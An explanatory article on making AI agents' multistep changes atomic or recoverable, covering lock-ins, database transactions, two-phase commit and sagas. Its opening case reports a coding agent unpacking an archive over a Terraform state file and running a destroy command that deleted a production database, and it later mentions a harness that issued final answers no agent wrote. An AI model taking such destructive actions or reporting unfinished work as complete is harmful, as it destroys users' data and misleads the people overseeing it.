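# Lock-ins that stop AI agents abandoning half-finished multistep operations

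## What a lock-in is and why half-finished changes are dangerous

Some changes to a computer system are safe only when they are complete or fully undone. The standard example is moving money from one account to another. A lock-in is a device that keeps such an operation open until it is in one of those two states. Database engineers worked out most of the known lock-ins decades ago, for ordinary programs. They matter again because AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools in a loop, now make long changes to live systems and can stop partway through. A harness is the software around each agent that runs its tool calls and controls when a run ends.

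### A cancelled command and a lost database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and records everything it has built in a state file. According to Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build all of it again. Grigorev saw far too many new resources in the output and cancelled Terraform's "apply" command, but it had already created some of the duplicates.

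Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it was deleting them, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the archive over the current state file. The agent then said that `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, would be cleaner than deleting items one by one, and Grigorev let it go ahead. The file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the database, with two and a half years of student submissions, as well as the network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots he had been counting on as backups. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and used it to restore the database, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, about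 24 hours after the deletion.

The cancellation left duplicates that had to be cleaned up, but losing the database took several more errors, which Grigorev lists. He had put both sites into one Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised against it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he was running the agent with its permission checks off, so the apply began while he was still wondering why the plan contained a hundred resources instead of five or six. He mentioned the archive before checking that the cleanup had finished, and he watched the destroy command start without stopping it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the root cause to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. The file missing from that laptop started the trouble, but it would not have led to the database's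 deletion without the later errors.

Before the archive arrived, the state file on the new laptop covered only what the cancelled apply had built. A destroy command run then should have removed the duplicates and left production alone. The agent's reasoning was sound for that file, but the file no longer existed. It was in the working folder and could have been used to undo the operation, but nothing protected it because nothing marked the operation as still open.

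### Where the word comes from

The design theorist Donald Norman uses "lock-in" for one of several "forcing functions", constraints that make a mistake hard to commit. In Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) a lock-in "keeps an operation active, preventing someone from prematurely stopping it". A baby's playpen is the household example. The software example is the message that appears when a user tries to quit a program without saving. An interlock, by contrast, enforces the order of steps, as when a microwave oven cuts its own power the moment someone opens the door. Norman's remaining type is the lockout, which keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event altogether, like a child-proof cap on a medicine bottle. (The commercial sense of the word, in which a company ties customers to its own products, is a different matter.)

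The save prompt lets the user quit after choosing to save or discard the work. A lock-in for an agent can be just as lenient, because undoing the operation is as acceptable as completing it. It has to stop the agent from leaving without deciding between the two.

Norman also warns that forcing functions are a nuisance in normal use and that people disable them, as Grigorev had done with the permission checks. After the incident he turned on deletion protection, made backups outside Terraform's reach, moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Most of these measures are what Norman calls lockouts, and the rest are safeguards in case those fail. They would probably have saved the database, but they would not keep a cancelled apply open until somebody had dealt with the changes it had already made.

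### Five steps and £200

A smaller operation shows the problem more clearly. An agent moves a customer with a £200 balance from an old billing service to a new one. It works through the steps in this order:

| Last step completed | Balance in old service | Balance in new service | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £200 | no account | £200 |
| 1. Open the new account | £200 | £0 | £200 |
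| 2. Credit it with £200 | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| 3. Set the old balance to zero | £0 | £200 | £200 |
| 4. Email the customer | £0 | £200 | £200 |
| 5. Delete the old account | no account | £200 | £200 |

If the agent stops after step 2, the customer has £400 across two services and can spend all of it. Swapping steps 2 and 3 does not help, because the old balance would then go to zero before the new account received anything, and if the agent stopped between the two steps, the customer would have nothing. As long as the two services change at separate moments, the total is temporarily wrong in either order, and the order only determines whether the company or the customer loses money if the agent stops there.

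The rule that the customer's total must stay at £200 is an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after the operation, whatever happens in between. A safe state is one in which the system can be left alone without harm. A state can satisfy the invariant and still be unsafe. After step 3 the total is £200 again, but nobody has told the customer where the account went, and a customer who logs in to the old service sees a balance of zero. For most purposes, only the states in the first and last rows of the table are safe.

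Each step in the table has a side effect, a change that a tool call makes outside the agent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how agents recover from faults, separates three things that people tend to lump together as side effects: the request sent over the network, the lasting change in the remote service, and the result the business wanted. For step 2, these are the call to the new service, the new line in its ledger, and a customer who has £200 there. The agent may have sent the request without the ledger changing. The ledger may also have changed twice, in which case the customer has too much money and both calls look successful.

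An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting the old balance to zero is idempotent, but crediting £200 or sending an email is not. An agent that is unsure whether a step went through can simply repeat it if it is idempotent. Repeating any other step is unsafe without some further protection.

To commit is to make a group of changes final. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's run as one that commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every invariant. The billing agent's operation has no single commit, because each service makes its own change final as soon as it carries out the request. According to Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, the common software for coordinating agents likewise treats a tool's effect as settled when the tool returns, which is how faults leave partial effects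 behind.

That leaves two ways to resolve a half-finished operation. Rolling back means returning to the state before the operation began. After step 2, the agent would take the £200 back out of the new account and close it. Rolling forward means finishing the remaining steps, starting here with setting the old balance to zero. Rolling back gets harder as the operation proceeds, since nobody can unsend the email of step 4, and the best available remedy is a compensating action such as a second email with a correction. Both also require knowing which steps have happened, and how much anyone knows about that depends on how the agent came to stop.

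### Four ways to leave

When the process running an agent crashes, the agent loses everything since its last saved checkpoint, but the billing services keep whatever they had committed. The checkpoint may therefore be missing changes that were already made, and restarting the agent from it doesn't undo them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored agent can repeat committed actions, including payments. A billing agent that crashed just after step 2, with a checkpoint from just after step 1, would credit the customer again.

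A crash can also look like a normal finish. Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs on hand-built systems, a model provider's content filter had killed the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The tasks were research questions, so little was at stake outside the run. In a billing operation, the same harness would have reported a result for work that had stopped partway through.

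After a timeout, the agent is usually still running and knows how the earlier steps went, but it doesn't know what happened to the request that timed out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes three possibilities: the service never carried out the request, it carried out the request but the reply got lost, or it has yet to carry out the request because the request is still on its way. The agent can't tell at that moment which of these is true. If step 2 times out, the new balance may be £0, or £200, or £0 now and £200 in a minute and a half. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, observe that most agent systems nevertheless assume that a tool call either succeeds or fails. The whole run can also time out, if the harness limits the agent's time or turns and the agent reaches that limit. The record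 of completed calls is then intact, but the agent gets no further turn to use it.

A change of course is different, because the agent is still running, has lost nothing and can list what it has done. The uncertainty is about the goal. If a user writes "leave this customer on the old service after all" just after step 2 finishes, the half-completed move becomes a mistake. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through web tasks with additions, corrections and withdrawals. When the user added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached the updated goal within thirty further actions in about 55% of tasks. Those models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the interruptions were mild, since none invalidated work already done. Agents also change course unprompted, as Grigorev's did when it gave up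 deleting duplicates one by one and switched to the destroy command.

Last, a person may order a stop, as when Grigorev cancelled the apply. If the order arrives between two tool calls, the record is complete and the state is as clear as it can be. If it arrives during a call, the effect is the same as a timeout, because stopping the agent does not recall a request it has already sent. The person may also want the agent to do nothing more, which prevents it from cleaning up even though it knows the most about what was done.

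Recovery from a crash or timeout depends heavily on when the fault strikes. Sah and colleagues gave two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, four workflows that can get stuck partway: a cloud deployment, a change of database structure, a file upload and a Git operation. They counted only cases in which the same agent finished the same workflow when there was no fault. Retrying recovered 77% of runs when the fault struck before any change, and 43% when the change had gone through and only the reply was lost. It recovered none of the 310 runs in which the fault struck during the change.

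Checking the actual state before retrying raised the figure for lost replies to 75%, but the figure for faults during the change only to 26%. All of that 26% came from the cloud deployment, where a public query showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could go straight on to redirecting the traffic. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and in the upload, the available query did not show the partial files. Sah and colleagues tested only four workflows, in a sandbox with one fault per run, and chose them because they are dangerous to leave half-finished. The evidence is narrow, but it convincingly shows that an agent able to do a whole job may be unable to rescue one that is half done.

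### How often a run ends in the middle

Suppose an operation has ten steps, each succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, and the run stops at the first failure. All ten steps succeed in about 90.4% of runs (0.99¹⁰). Another 1% fail at the first step and leave no changes behind. The remaining 8.6% or so stop after completing at least one step, so nearly nine in ten failures leave the operation half-finished.

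On the same assumptions, the five-step billing operation has a 0.98% chance (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01) of stopping between steps 2 and 3. If a company moved 10,000 customers, about 98 would be left holding £400. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9% would reduce that to about ten, but someone would still have to find those accounts.

Wang and colleagues use the same formula to show that an agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error, but they call it only a baseline. Real steps are not independent. Agents recover from some errors, but some errors lead to others. In one early result that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-4's file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

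The formula seems to underestimate success on long chains of dependent calls to web services. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If the subtasks were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. The other likely reason is that a model that handles the early part of a workflow tends to handle the rest.

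Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Toby Ord gave up an earlier hypothesis of constant risk and now holds that the risk falls as the agent proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show this. If hard tasks carry a high constant risk and easy tasks a low one, the runs that last longest will mostly be on easy tasks, so the risk will seem to fall as runs go on even though it is constant within each task. The objection is sound, and settling the question requires repeated runs of the same task.

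None of this prevents half-finished runs. If the risk of failure fell as a run went on, more of the failures would happen at early steps, but only a failure at the first step is harmless. Even that isn't always harmless, because the calculation assumes that a failed step changes nothing, and a step that timed out may have made its change anyway.

### Binding the agent or binding the operation

A lock-in can forbid the agent to leave while an operation is unfinished, or it can require somebody to finish or undo the operation even if the agent leaves. A word processor has both kinds. If a user tries to quit with unsaved changes, the program shows a save prompt before it closes. The prompt is no help after a power cut, so the program also keeps a recovery file, which it offers to whoever opens it next.

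The usual way to bind an agent is a completion gate, a check in the harness that refuses to end the run while work remains. A gate takes few resources, and it leaves the work with the agent that knows most about it. The agent that credited the new account, for example, still has the request, the replies and the reasons in its context. A gate suits an agent that drifts off to another plan or declares the task finished too soon. It can't help after a crash, because the agent is no longer running. It is worse than having no gate when a person orders the agent to stop, because it keeps the agent working against the wishes of the person in charge.

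Binding the operation takes more machinery. Something outside the agent has to record each action before the agent takes it, along with what would complete or undo the work. A person or program then has to check the open entries and be able to act on them. But the record survives a crash, and it lets a person halt the agent at once without abandoning the customer. If the billing agent crashes after step 2, another agent, a scheduled job or a clerk the next morning can set the old balance to zero from an entry that lists steps 1 and 2 as done and steps 3 to 5 as open.

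## Atomic transactions in one database and across several

Since the 1970s, databases have bound the operation and left the program that requests it free to crash. Their device is the atomic transaction, a group of changes of which either all take effect or none does. Suppose for the moment that one company keeps both sets of billing accounts in a single database, so that the customer's two balances are rows in the same table. After opening the new account, the agent can send steps 2 and 3 as one transaction:

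```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE balances SET amount = amount + 200 WHERE account = 'new';
UPDATE balances SET amount = 0 WHERE account = 'old';
COMMIT;
```

If anything stops the agent before the last line runs, the customer still has £200 in the old account and nothing in the new one, so nobody has to repair anything.

### The log and the commit record

A disk cannot change two rows in different places at the same instant, so a power cut can happen between the two writes. Databases usually handle this with write-ahead logging, which means describing each change in a log before changing the table on disk. A log record holds the transaction's number, the old value and the new value. When the program sends COMMIT, the database adds a commit record to the log, waits until the disk has stored it, and only then reports success. Both updates therefore depend on that one small write, which is either in the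 log or not.

For the transfer, the complete log looks like this:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Transaction 7 begins |
| 2 | Transaction 7 changes the new balance from £0 to £200 |
| 3 | Transaction 7 changes the old balance from £200 to £0 |
| 4 | Transaction 7 commits |

Suppose the power fails after record 3. The database normally changes tables in memory and copies the changes to disk later, but it may already have copied some of them to free up space. In the worst case, the disk now shows £200 in each account, which is the £400 state from the five-step example. On restart, the database repairs this from the log. The best-known procedure is ARIES, published in 1992 by C. Mohan and colleagues at IBM. It makes three passes. The analysis pass finds the transactions that have no commit record. The redo pass repeats every logged change that is missing from the disk, even those of unfinished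 transactions. This restores the state at the moment of the crash, with £200 in the new account and £0 in the old one. The undo pass then works backwards through transaction 7 and restores the old values. It logs each reversal as it goes, so that if the database crashes again during the repair, it won't reverse the same change twice.

If the power fails just after record 4, the disk may still hold the balances from before the transfer. The redo pass applies records 2 and 3, and the undo pass doesn't reverse them because the log contains the commit record. The customer has £200 in the new account, even if the agent never received the reply to its COMMIT.

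An agent that loses its connection at that moment does not know whether the change went through, but it can find out with one query for the balance. In tests by Sah and colleagues, retrying never fixed faults that occurred in the middle of a change. Transactions eliminate these faults because, after a restart, the change is either complete or never happened.

Jim Gray described transactions in these terms in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), and two years later Theo Haerder and Andreas Reuter coined the acronym ACID for the properties of a transaction. Atomicity is the all-or-nothing rule. Consistency means a transaction takes the database from one valid state to another. Isolation means other users don't see a transaction's unfinished work, so nobody can spend the £400 that exists for a moment between the two updates. Durability means a committed change survives a crash.

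If the connection is lost, the database rolls back the transaction by default. This makes transactions attractive for agents, because the agent does not have to detect that it has failed, keep a record of what it did or choose to clean up. Unlike a completion gate, a rollback works just as well when the agent is no longer running.

The protection covers only what the agent puts between BEGIN and COMMIT. Without a BEGIN, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, commits each statement separately, so an agent that sends the two updates as separate tool calls risks the £400 gap again. Cockroach Labs' *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026) recommends using a transaction wherever an interruption could leave data that looks valid but is wrong. The company sells a database, but the advice is sound. Its example is an agent that marks a task as complete and crashes before saving the result.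 Each row passes the database's checks, and the agent's next run treats the task as finished.

A transaction also doesn't stop an agent from committing the wrong changes. An agent that credits the new account and sends COMMIT before debiting the old one makes half the transfer durable. *Agentic Transaction* proposes validating each round of work before its effects spread. In the billing case, a program could add up the customer's balances just before COMMIT and roll back unless the total is £200.

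None of this can undo the email in step 4, since no log record can bring it back. Write-ahead logging works because each record holds the information the database needs to redo or undo a change. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) point out in *LogAct* that an agent's actions can be arbitrary code that comes with no such information, so logging them does not make them reversible.

### What a slow agent does to an open transaction

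A program that sends all four lines together finishes the transfer in a few milliseconds. An agent that sends them one by one has to generate text in between, which takes seconds or minutes. Database theory assumes a bounded time between reading data and committing, according to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), but a model's inference has no such bound.

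Meanwhile, every row the transaction has updated stays locked until the transaction ends. If the agent thinks for three minutes after crediting the new account, other programs can't charge that account for those three minutes. Even a transaction that has only read from a table can cause delays, as *how to deal with long running transactions oltp* notes. Its weak lock blocks changes to the table's structure, and later queries on the table then queue behind the blocked change.

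PostgreSQL has a further problem because it updates a row by writing a new version next to the old one, which it shows to other transactions only after the commit. It therefore needs no undo pass after a crash, but a process called vacuum has to delete the old versions later. If a transaction has written something and then sits idle, vacuum cannot remove any version that became obsolete after the transaction began, anywhere in that database. *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout* reports that tables become bloated after some hours. After days, the database runs into trouble with its transaction numbers, which it has to reuse because the counter is finite. A transaction that has only read is usually less harmful at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, since it keeps its locks but does not hold up vacuum between statements.

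PostgreSQL has a setting that closes any session that sits idle inside an open transaction for too long. According to postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*, the setting is off by default. Bytebase's *postgres timeout* adds that the database also rolls back the transaction, leaving the data in a safe state.

It is hard to choose a good value for an agent, though. A limit of thirty seconds throws away the work of an agent that reasons for a minute, while a limit of ten minutes allows ten minutes of locks. The clock also restarts with every statement, so under a two-minute limit an agent that sends one query a minute can hold its locks all afternoon. (PostgreSQL 17 added a separate limit on the total length of a transaction.)

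The timeout can cause the damage the transaction was meant to prevent. Suppose it occurs after the agent has credited the new account, and the agent's database tool opens a new connection without telling the agent. The database has rolled back the credit, but the agent's context still lists it as done. The agent then sets the old balance to zero, and that statement commits on its own because the new connection has no open transaction, so the customer's money is in neither account. A tool for agents should therefore report a lost transaction as an error and refuse further statements until the agent starts again from BEGIN.

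Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured what happens when several slow agents share the same data. On ten tasks that they designed to create conflicts, they first had each agent lock everything it read or wrote until it finished. The agents deadlocked, each waiting for a lock that another held, 0.81 times per trial, and working in parallel made them only 1.04 times as fast as working one after another. Lyu and colleagues then tried optimistic control, which uses no locks. When an agent tries to commit, the system checks whether anyone has changed what the agent read and, if so, discards all the agent's work. Agents lost their work this way 0.95 times per trial. They ran at 0.93 times the speed of working one after another and used 1.83 times the tokens. With no coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials passed.

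Their own system lets agents write immediately and notifies an agent when someone changes what it has read, so it can repair only the affected steps. It ran 1.4 times as fast as serial execution and used 1.15 times the tokens, with correctness within 5% of serial execution. But it gives up the private, unfinished state that atomic transactions depend on. Every change takes effect immediately, and undoing it requires a reversing action that the tool's author has prepared in advance.

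Often the simplest cure is to do the thinking before the transaction begins. The agent reads the balances, works out what to change, and hands all the statements to an ordinary program in one tool call. Since the balance may have changed while the agent was thinking, the statement should say what the agent expected to find:

```sql
UPDATE balances SET amount = 0 WHERE account = 'old' AND amount = 200;
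```

If the customer has spent £50 in the meantime, the update changes no row, and the program rolls back and reports the new balance. The locks last for milliseconds, and the agent never holds a transaction open. The method fails when the agent must see the result of one change before deciding on the next, for instance when it restructures a table and then runs tests. The agent can do such work in separately committed steps, as in a saga, or on a copy.

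### Working on a copy and publishing it in one step

An agent that works on a copy of the data can take as long as it needs. Nobody else reads the copy, so the agent needs no locks on the original, and the original stays unchanged if the agent crashes or abandons the work. Publishing the result is harder, because copying the changes over one by one would bring back the problems of a half-finished operation. These systems therefore publish the result through one small change that the storage can make atomically.

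For a single file, that change is a rename. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Write*, built a file-writing tool for coding agents that works as follows:

1. It writes the new content to a temporary file and forces it onto the disk.
2. It reads the file back and compares its hash, a short fingerprint of the content, with that of the intended text.
3. It renames the temporary file to the name of the real one, which replaces the old file in a single step.

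A crash before the rename leaves the old file intact and, at worst, a stray temporary file next to it. The agent can also supply the hash of the version it read earlier, and the tool then writes only if the file hasn't changed since. Agyemang and colleagues report a fifty-fold reduction in the probability of data loss, but this estimate draws partly on a small language model's ranking of failure types, so it isn't evidence that the method works. A better reason to trust the method is that programmers have relied for decades on writing a temporary file and then renaming it. However, it protects only one file at a time. If an agent has to change three files together and crashes after the second, each file is intact, but the third no longer matches the other two.

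Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, extend the idea to a whole folder with a file system called BranchFS. Each agent sees the complete folder, but BranchFS stores only the files that the agent changes, in a separate layer. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took about as long, and committing 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. When several agents try different solutions, the first to commit wins and the system invalidates the other branches, so it never has to combine two results. Wang and Zheng call the commit atomic, but they describe it as deleting files first and then copying the changed ones into the parent folder one after another, and they don't explain how the system would recover from a crash partway through. A power cut could therefore leave the parent with a mixture of old and new files, even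 though other processes may well never see one during a normal commit.

Databases can branch too. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small SQL database that runs in a web browser, where a branch is little more than a marker for a point in the history of row versions. An agent can drop the branch and return to the state before it began, with nothing to clean up. Ordinary transactions have a similar feature, savepoints, which let a program roll back part of a transaction without giving up the rest. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) explain in *BranchBench* that savepoints are not enough for agents because they vanish with the session, allow only one line of work at a time, and need the long open transaction that the agent was supposed to avoid.

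Ang and colleagues also measured how branching affects speed in existing databases. Dolt, which stores data much as the version-control program Git does, created branches almost instantly, but reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon, a cloud version of PostgreSQL, read data at nearly normal speed but took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Network delay explains part of that gap, because Neon ran as a hosted service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own machine. None of the systems finished all five of the researchers' workloads within two hours, though some of those workloads call for a thousand branches. An agent that moves one customer needs only one branch, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

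Merging matters more. Ang and colleagues report that Dolt is the only system in their comparison with built-in operations for comparing and merging branches. An agent can safely try a change on a Neon branch and discard it, but because Neon has no such operations, the agent must then make the change again on the real database, with or without a transaction.

The billing example really has two databases, and a rename or a branch in one of them does nothing for the other. Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, built a layer that publishes changes to several data stores at once without modifying any of them. Every version of a record carries a range of numbers, and a reader sees the version whose range contains the reader's current position. Say that everyone reads the main data at position 40. To publish a branch, Chronos goes through these stages:

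1. It reserves the range from 41 upwards, so that no other merge can use it.
2. It writes the new balances to both databases with that range attached and cuts the range of the old balances off at 41. Readers at 40 still see the old balances.
3. After both databases have confirmed that the new versions are safely on disk, it changes the position from 40 to 42 in a small transaction in its own central database.

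That last step makes both new balances visible together, so no crash leaves readers with £400. If one billing database crashes during the second stage, the position remains at 40 and the new balances stay hidden. Chronos can later finish the job or delete the new balances, because the reservation is on disk. If the central database crashes, its log shows whether the position had moved.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with simulated incident investigations, in which each agent published a report as a file, a database row and a search-index entry. With 32 agents and no coordination, only 10 finished cleanly, and a checking program counted 154 cases in which readers could see a report without its matching entries. A global lock prevented that but took 6,876 seconds, while Chronos took 378. With up to 128 agents using Chronos, no reader saw a partial merge. In their tests, Chronos made ordinary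 database work 1.12 to 1.75 times slower. They also completed all five workloads that Ang and colleagues had designed.

The guarantee holds only if every program reads and writes through Chronos. A program that queries one of the databases directly gets hidden versions along with visible ones. For the billing move, one company therefore has to control both databases and every program that uses them.

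Working on a copy also postpones conflicts. If the customer spends £50 from the old account while the agent is working on its branch, Chronos compares three values for the old balance: £200 when the branch began, £0 on the branch and £150 in the main data. Because the balance has changed in both places, Chronos does not publish the branch until an agent, a person or a fixed rule has resolved the conflict. But if the old service stores payments as separate rows and calculates the balance from them, the agent's branch adds a row that moves £200 out and the customer adds another that spends £50. No single row has changed on both sides, so the merge goes through and leaves the old account £50 overdrawn. Zhou and colleagues leave such conflicts to the application, and Chronos cannot yet enforce a database's own rules, such as a ban on negative balances. The agent, or preferably a fixed program,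 should therefore check the total again just before publishing.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit is the older way to make several databases commit together, and it doesn't require every reader to go through a new layer. It needs a coordinator, a program with its own log on disk, and databases that support a prepare step. With the old and the new billing database as participants, it runs like this:

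1. A program credits £200 in the new database and sets the balance to zero in the old one, each inside an open transaction.
2. The coordinator asks both databases to prepare.
3. Each database checks that it can commit and writes everything it needs for that to disk. It then votes yes and keeps its locks. A database that cannot commit votes no and rolls back.
4. If both votes are yes, the coordinator writes a commit record to its own log, and the transfer is now final. If a vote is no or fails to arrive, the coordinator decides to abort.
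5. The coordinator sends the decision to both databases, which carry it out, release their locks and confirm.

Each database may roll back on its own for any reason, such as a timeout or a lost connection, until it votes yes. It must then wait for the coordinator's decision, because the coordinator may already have committed based on that vote, and the other database may have acted on the decision. A database that restarts after a crash finds the prepared transaction on its disk, takes its locks again and keeps waiting.

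Preparing a transaction creates a strict lock-in that persists even if every process involved crashes, and the participant cannot end it on its own. In PostgreSQL, a lost connection normally rolls the transaction back, but after `PREPARE TRANSACTION` the transaction no longer belongs to any connection and stays open until somebody sends `COMMIT PREPARED` or `ROLLBACK PREPARED`.

### When the coordinator crashes

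The price of this strictness becomes clear when the coordinator fails. What the databases can do by themselves depends on when that happens:

| Moment of the crash | What the databases can do alone | Outcome after the coordinator restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Before either database has voted | Time out and roll back | Rolled back |
| After both yes votes, before the coordinator's commit record | Only wait | Rolled back, since the log holds no decision |
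| After the commit record, before any message goes out | Only wait | Committed |
| After one database has received the decision to commit | The other can copy the decision if it can reach the first | Committed |

The databases cannot distinguish a crash just before the commit record from a crash just after it. A database is in doubt when it has voted yes and cannot determine whether the operation was committed. If each database decided on its own, the new one could commit while the old one rolled back, leaving the customer with £400, or the reverse could happen, leaving the customer with nothing. The protocol therefore makes both databases wait, which is why computer scientists call it a blocking protocol. The customer's money is safe, but both rows stay locked, so any payment from either account also has to wait.

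If the coordinator never comes back, the prepared transactions remain, even after the database restarts. The timeout for idle sessions doesn't help, because there is no session left to close. PostgreSQL's developers call it unwise to leave a transaction prepared for long, because it interferes with vacuum and in extreme cases the database could shut down to avoid running out of transaction numbers. A single abandoned transfer of £200 could therefore stop the database for every customer. Postgres-XC's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, from the manual of an older offshoot of PostgreSQL, adds that the transaction keeps all its locks in the meantime. PostgreSQL ships with prepared transactions switched off. Anyone who turns them on should run a program that regularly checks `pg_prepared_xacts`, the system's list of prepared transactions, and raises an alarm about old ones.

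An administrator can break the deadlock by manually forcing one database to commit or roll back. XA, the industry standard for two-phase commit, calls this kind of guess a heuristic decision and defines result codes that let the database later report that it did not wait for the coordinator. The codes can reveal a wrong guess but do not correct it. Before forcing anything, the administrator should look for the coordinator's log and check what the other database did, because either may show the coordinator's actual decision.

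A better remedy is to ensure that the failure of one machine cannot lose the decision. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2006), Jim Gray and Leslie Lamport proposed Paxos Commit, which stores each participant's vote on several machines called acceptors. A system with 2F + 1 acceptors tolerates F failures, so five acceptors tolerate two. If the machine that leads the protocol crashes, another reads the votes from a majority of the acceptors and completes the protocol. Gray and Lamport showed that ordinary two-phase commit is the special case F = 0, with a single acceptor whose failure blocks every participant. Google's Spanner database similarly replicates both the coordinator and the participants.

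Replication removes the blocking that a lost coordinator causes. It doesn't help a participant that is cut off from the majority, and it doesn't shorten the wait if the program in charge never requests a decision. A language model therefore should not be the coordinator. An agent that prepares both databases and then spends five minutes reasoning blocks them for that long, and one that crashes or moves on to another task leaves them in doubt. The agent should hand the complete transfer to an ordinary program with a durable log, and that program should send the prepare and commit messages. The agent can then stop at any point without leaving a participant waiting for it.

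### Why web services have no prepare step

Two-phase commit works among databases that one organisation runs. An agent mostly calls other companies' web services, and hardly any of them let a caller prepare a change and commit it later.

The main reason is that a service that voted yes would have to keep part of its data locked until the customer's software finished the transaction, even if that software had crashed and would never return. A careless or hostile client could freeze a warehouse's stock by preparing orders and not completing them. The service would also have to keep its promise to commit through its own crashes and upgrades, mostly to solve its customers' consistency problems rather than its own. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, add that companies built most of these systems for people, who send few requests and mean nearly all of them, whereas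 agents send many requests and later abandon or repeat a good part of them.

Two-phase commit also requires all participants to recognise the same transaction, but an email provider, a payment company and a code repository have no common protocol for passing its identifier along. Mraz and colleagues want services to accept such an identifier and to be able to reverse everything done under it. This is a programme for future research, and one of its open questions is how services would agree on the format.

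Some actions could not wait in a prepared state even if the service supported it. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's applications. The agent has to apply a new configuration and watch how the applications react before it can decide what to do next, which would be impossible if the cluster held the configuration back until commit.

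Mraz and colleagues' most realistic proposal is the try-confirm-cancel pattern, in which a service treats a change as tentative until the client confirms it. The service can let the tentative change expire, which protects it from clients that never come back but also removes the guarantee that makes two-phase commit atomic. If the new billing service confirms its £200 and the old service's hold expires a second before its confirmation arrives, the customer has £400 again. A longer expiry time makes this less likely but ties up the service's data for longer. Mraz and colleagues leave open how to set the limit for agents whose transactions run for minutes or hours.

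## Sagas: undoing completed steps with compensating actions

Web services commit each step as it happens, so an agent can undo earlier steps only with compensating actions, such as a refund for a charge. A saga formalizes this as a sequence of separately committed steps, each paired with a compensating action where one exists.

### The 1987 model

To avoid the delays that long database transactions cause, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn. Each is atomic, commits on its own and releases its locks, so other programs can work in between. For each step Ti, the developer also writes a compensating transaction Ci. The database system then guarantees one of two histories:

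- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j smaller than n

In the second history, step j+1 fails. It needs no compensation because it was an atomic transaction and left no changes. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In the billing move, for example, the new account has to stay open until the £200 has been moved out of it.

Undoing the completed steps is called backward recovery. The model also allows forward recovery, which relies on save points, stored records of how far the saga has got and what it needs to continue. If the billing saga has a save point after step 1 and fails at step 3, it can compensate step 2 and restart from the save point, which gives the history T1, T2, C2, T2, T3, T4, T5. With a save point after every step, the system can repeat the failed step until it succeeds and needs no compensations, provided the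 step is bound to succeed eventually.

### Which steps allow a way back

Database researchers later sorted the steps of a saga by how they behave after a failure. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, credit the scheme to Mehrotra and colleagues and define three classes:

- A compensatable step is one whose effect a later action can undo.
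- A retriable step is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts.
- A pivot is neither. Their example is buying a non-refundable plane ticket, which nobody can undo and which may also never become available.

Compensatable steps have to come first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. The saga can undo its completed steps until the pivot commits, and after that it can retry the remaining steps until they succeed. A retriable step can safely come before the pivot if it is also compensatable, but a step that may fail permanently must never follow one that can't be undone.

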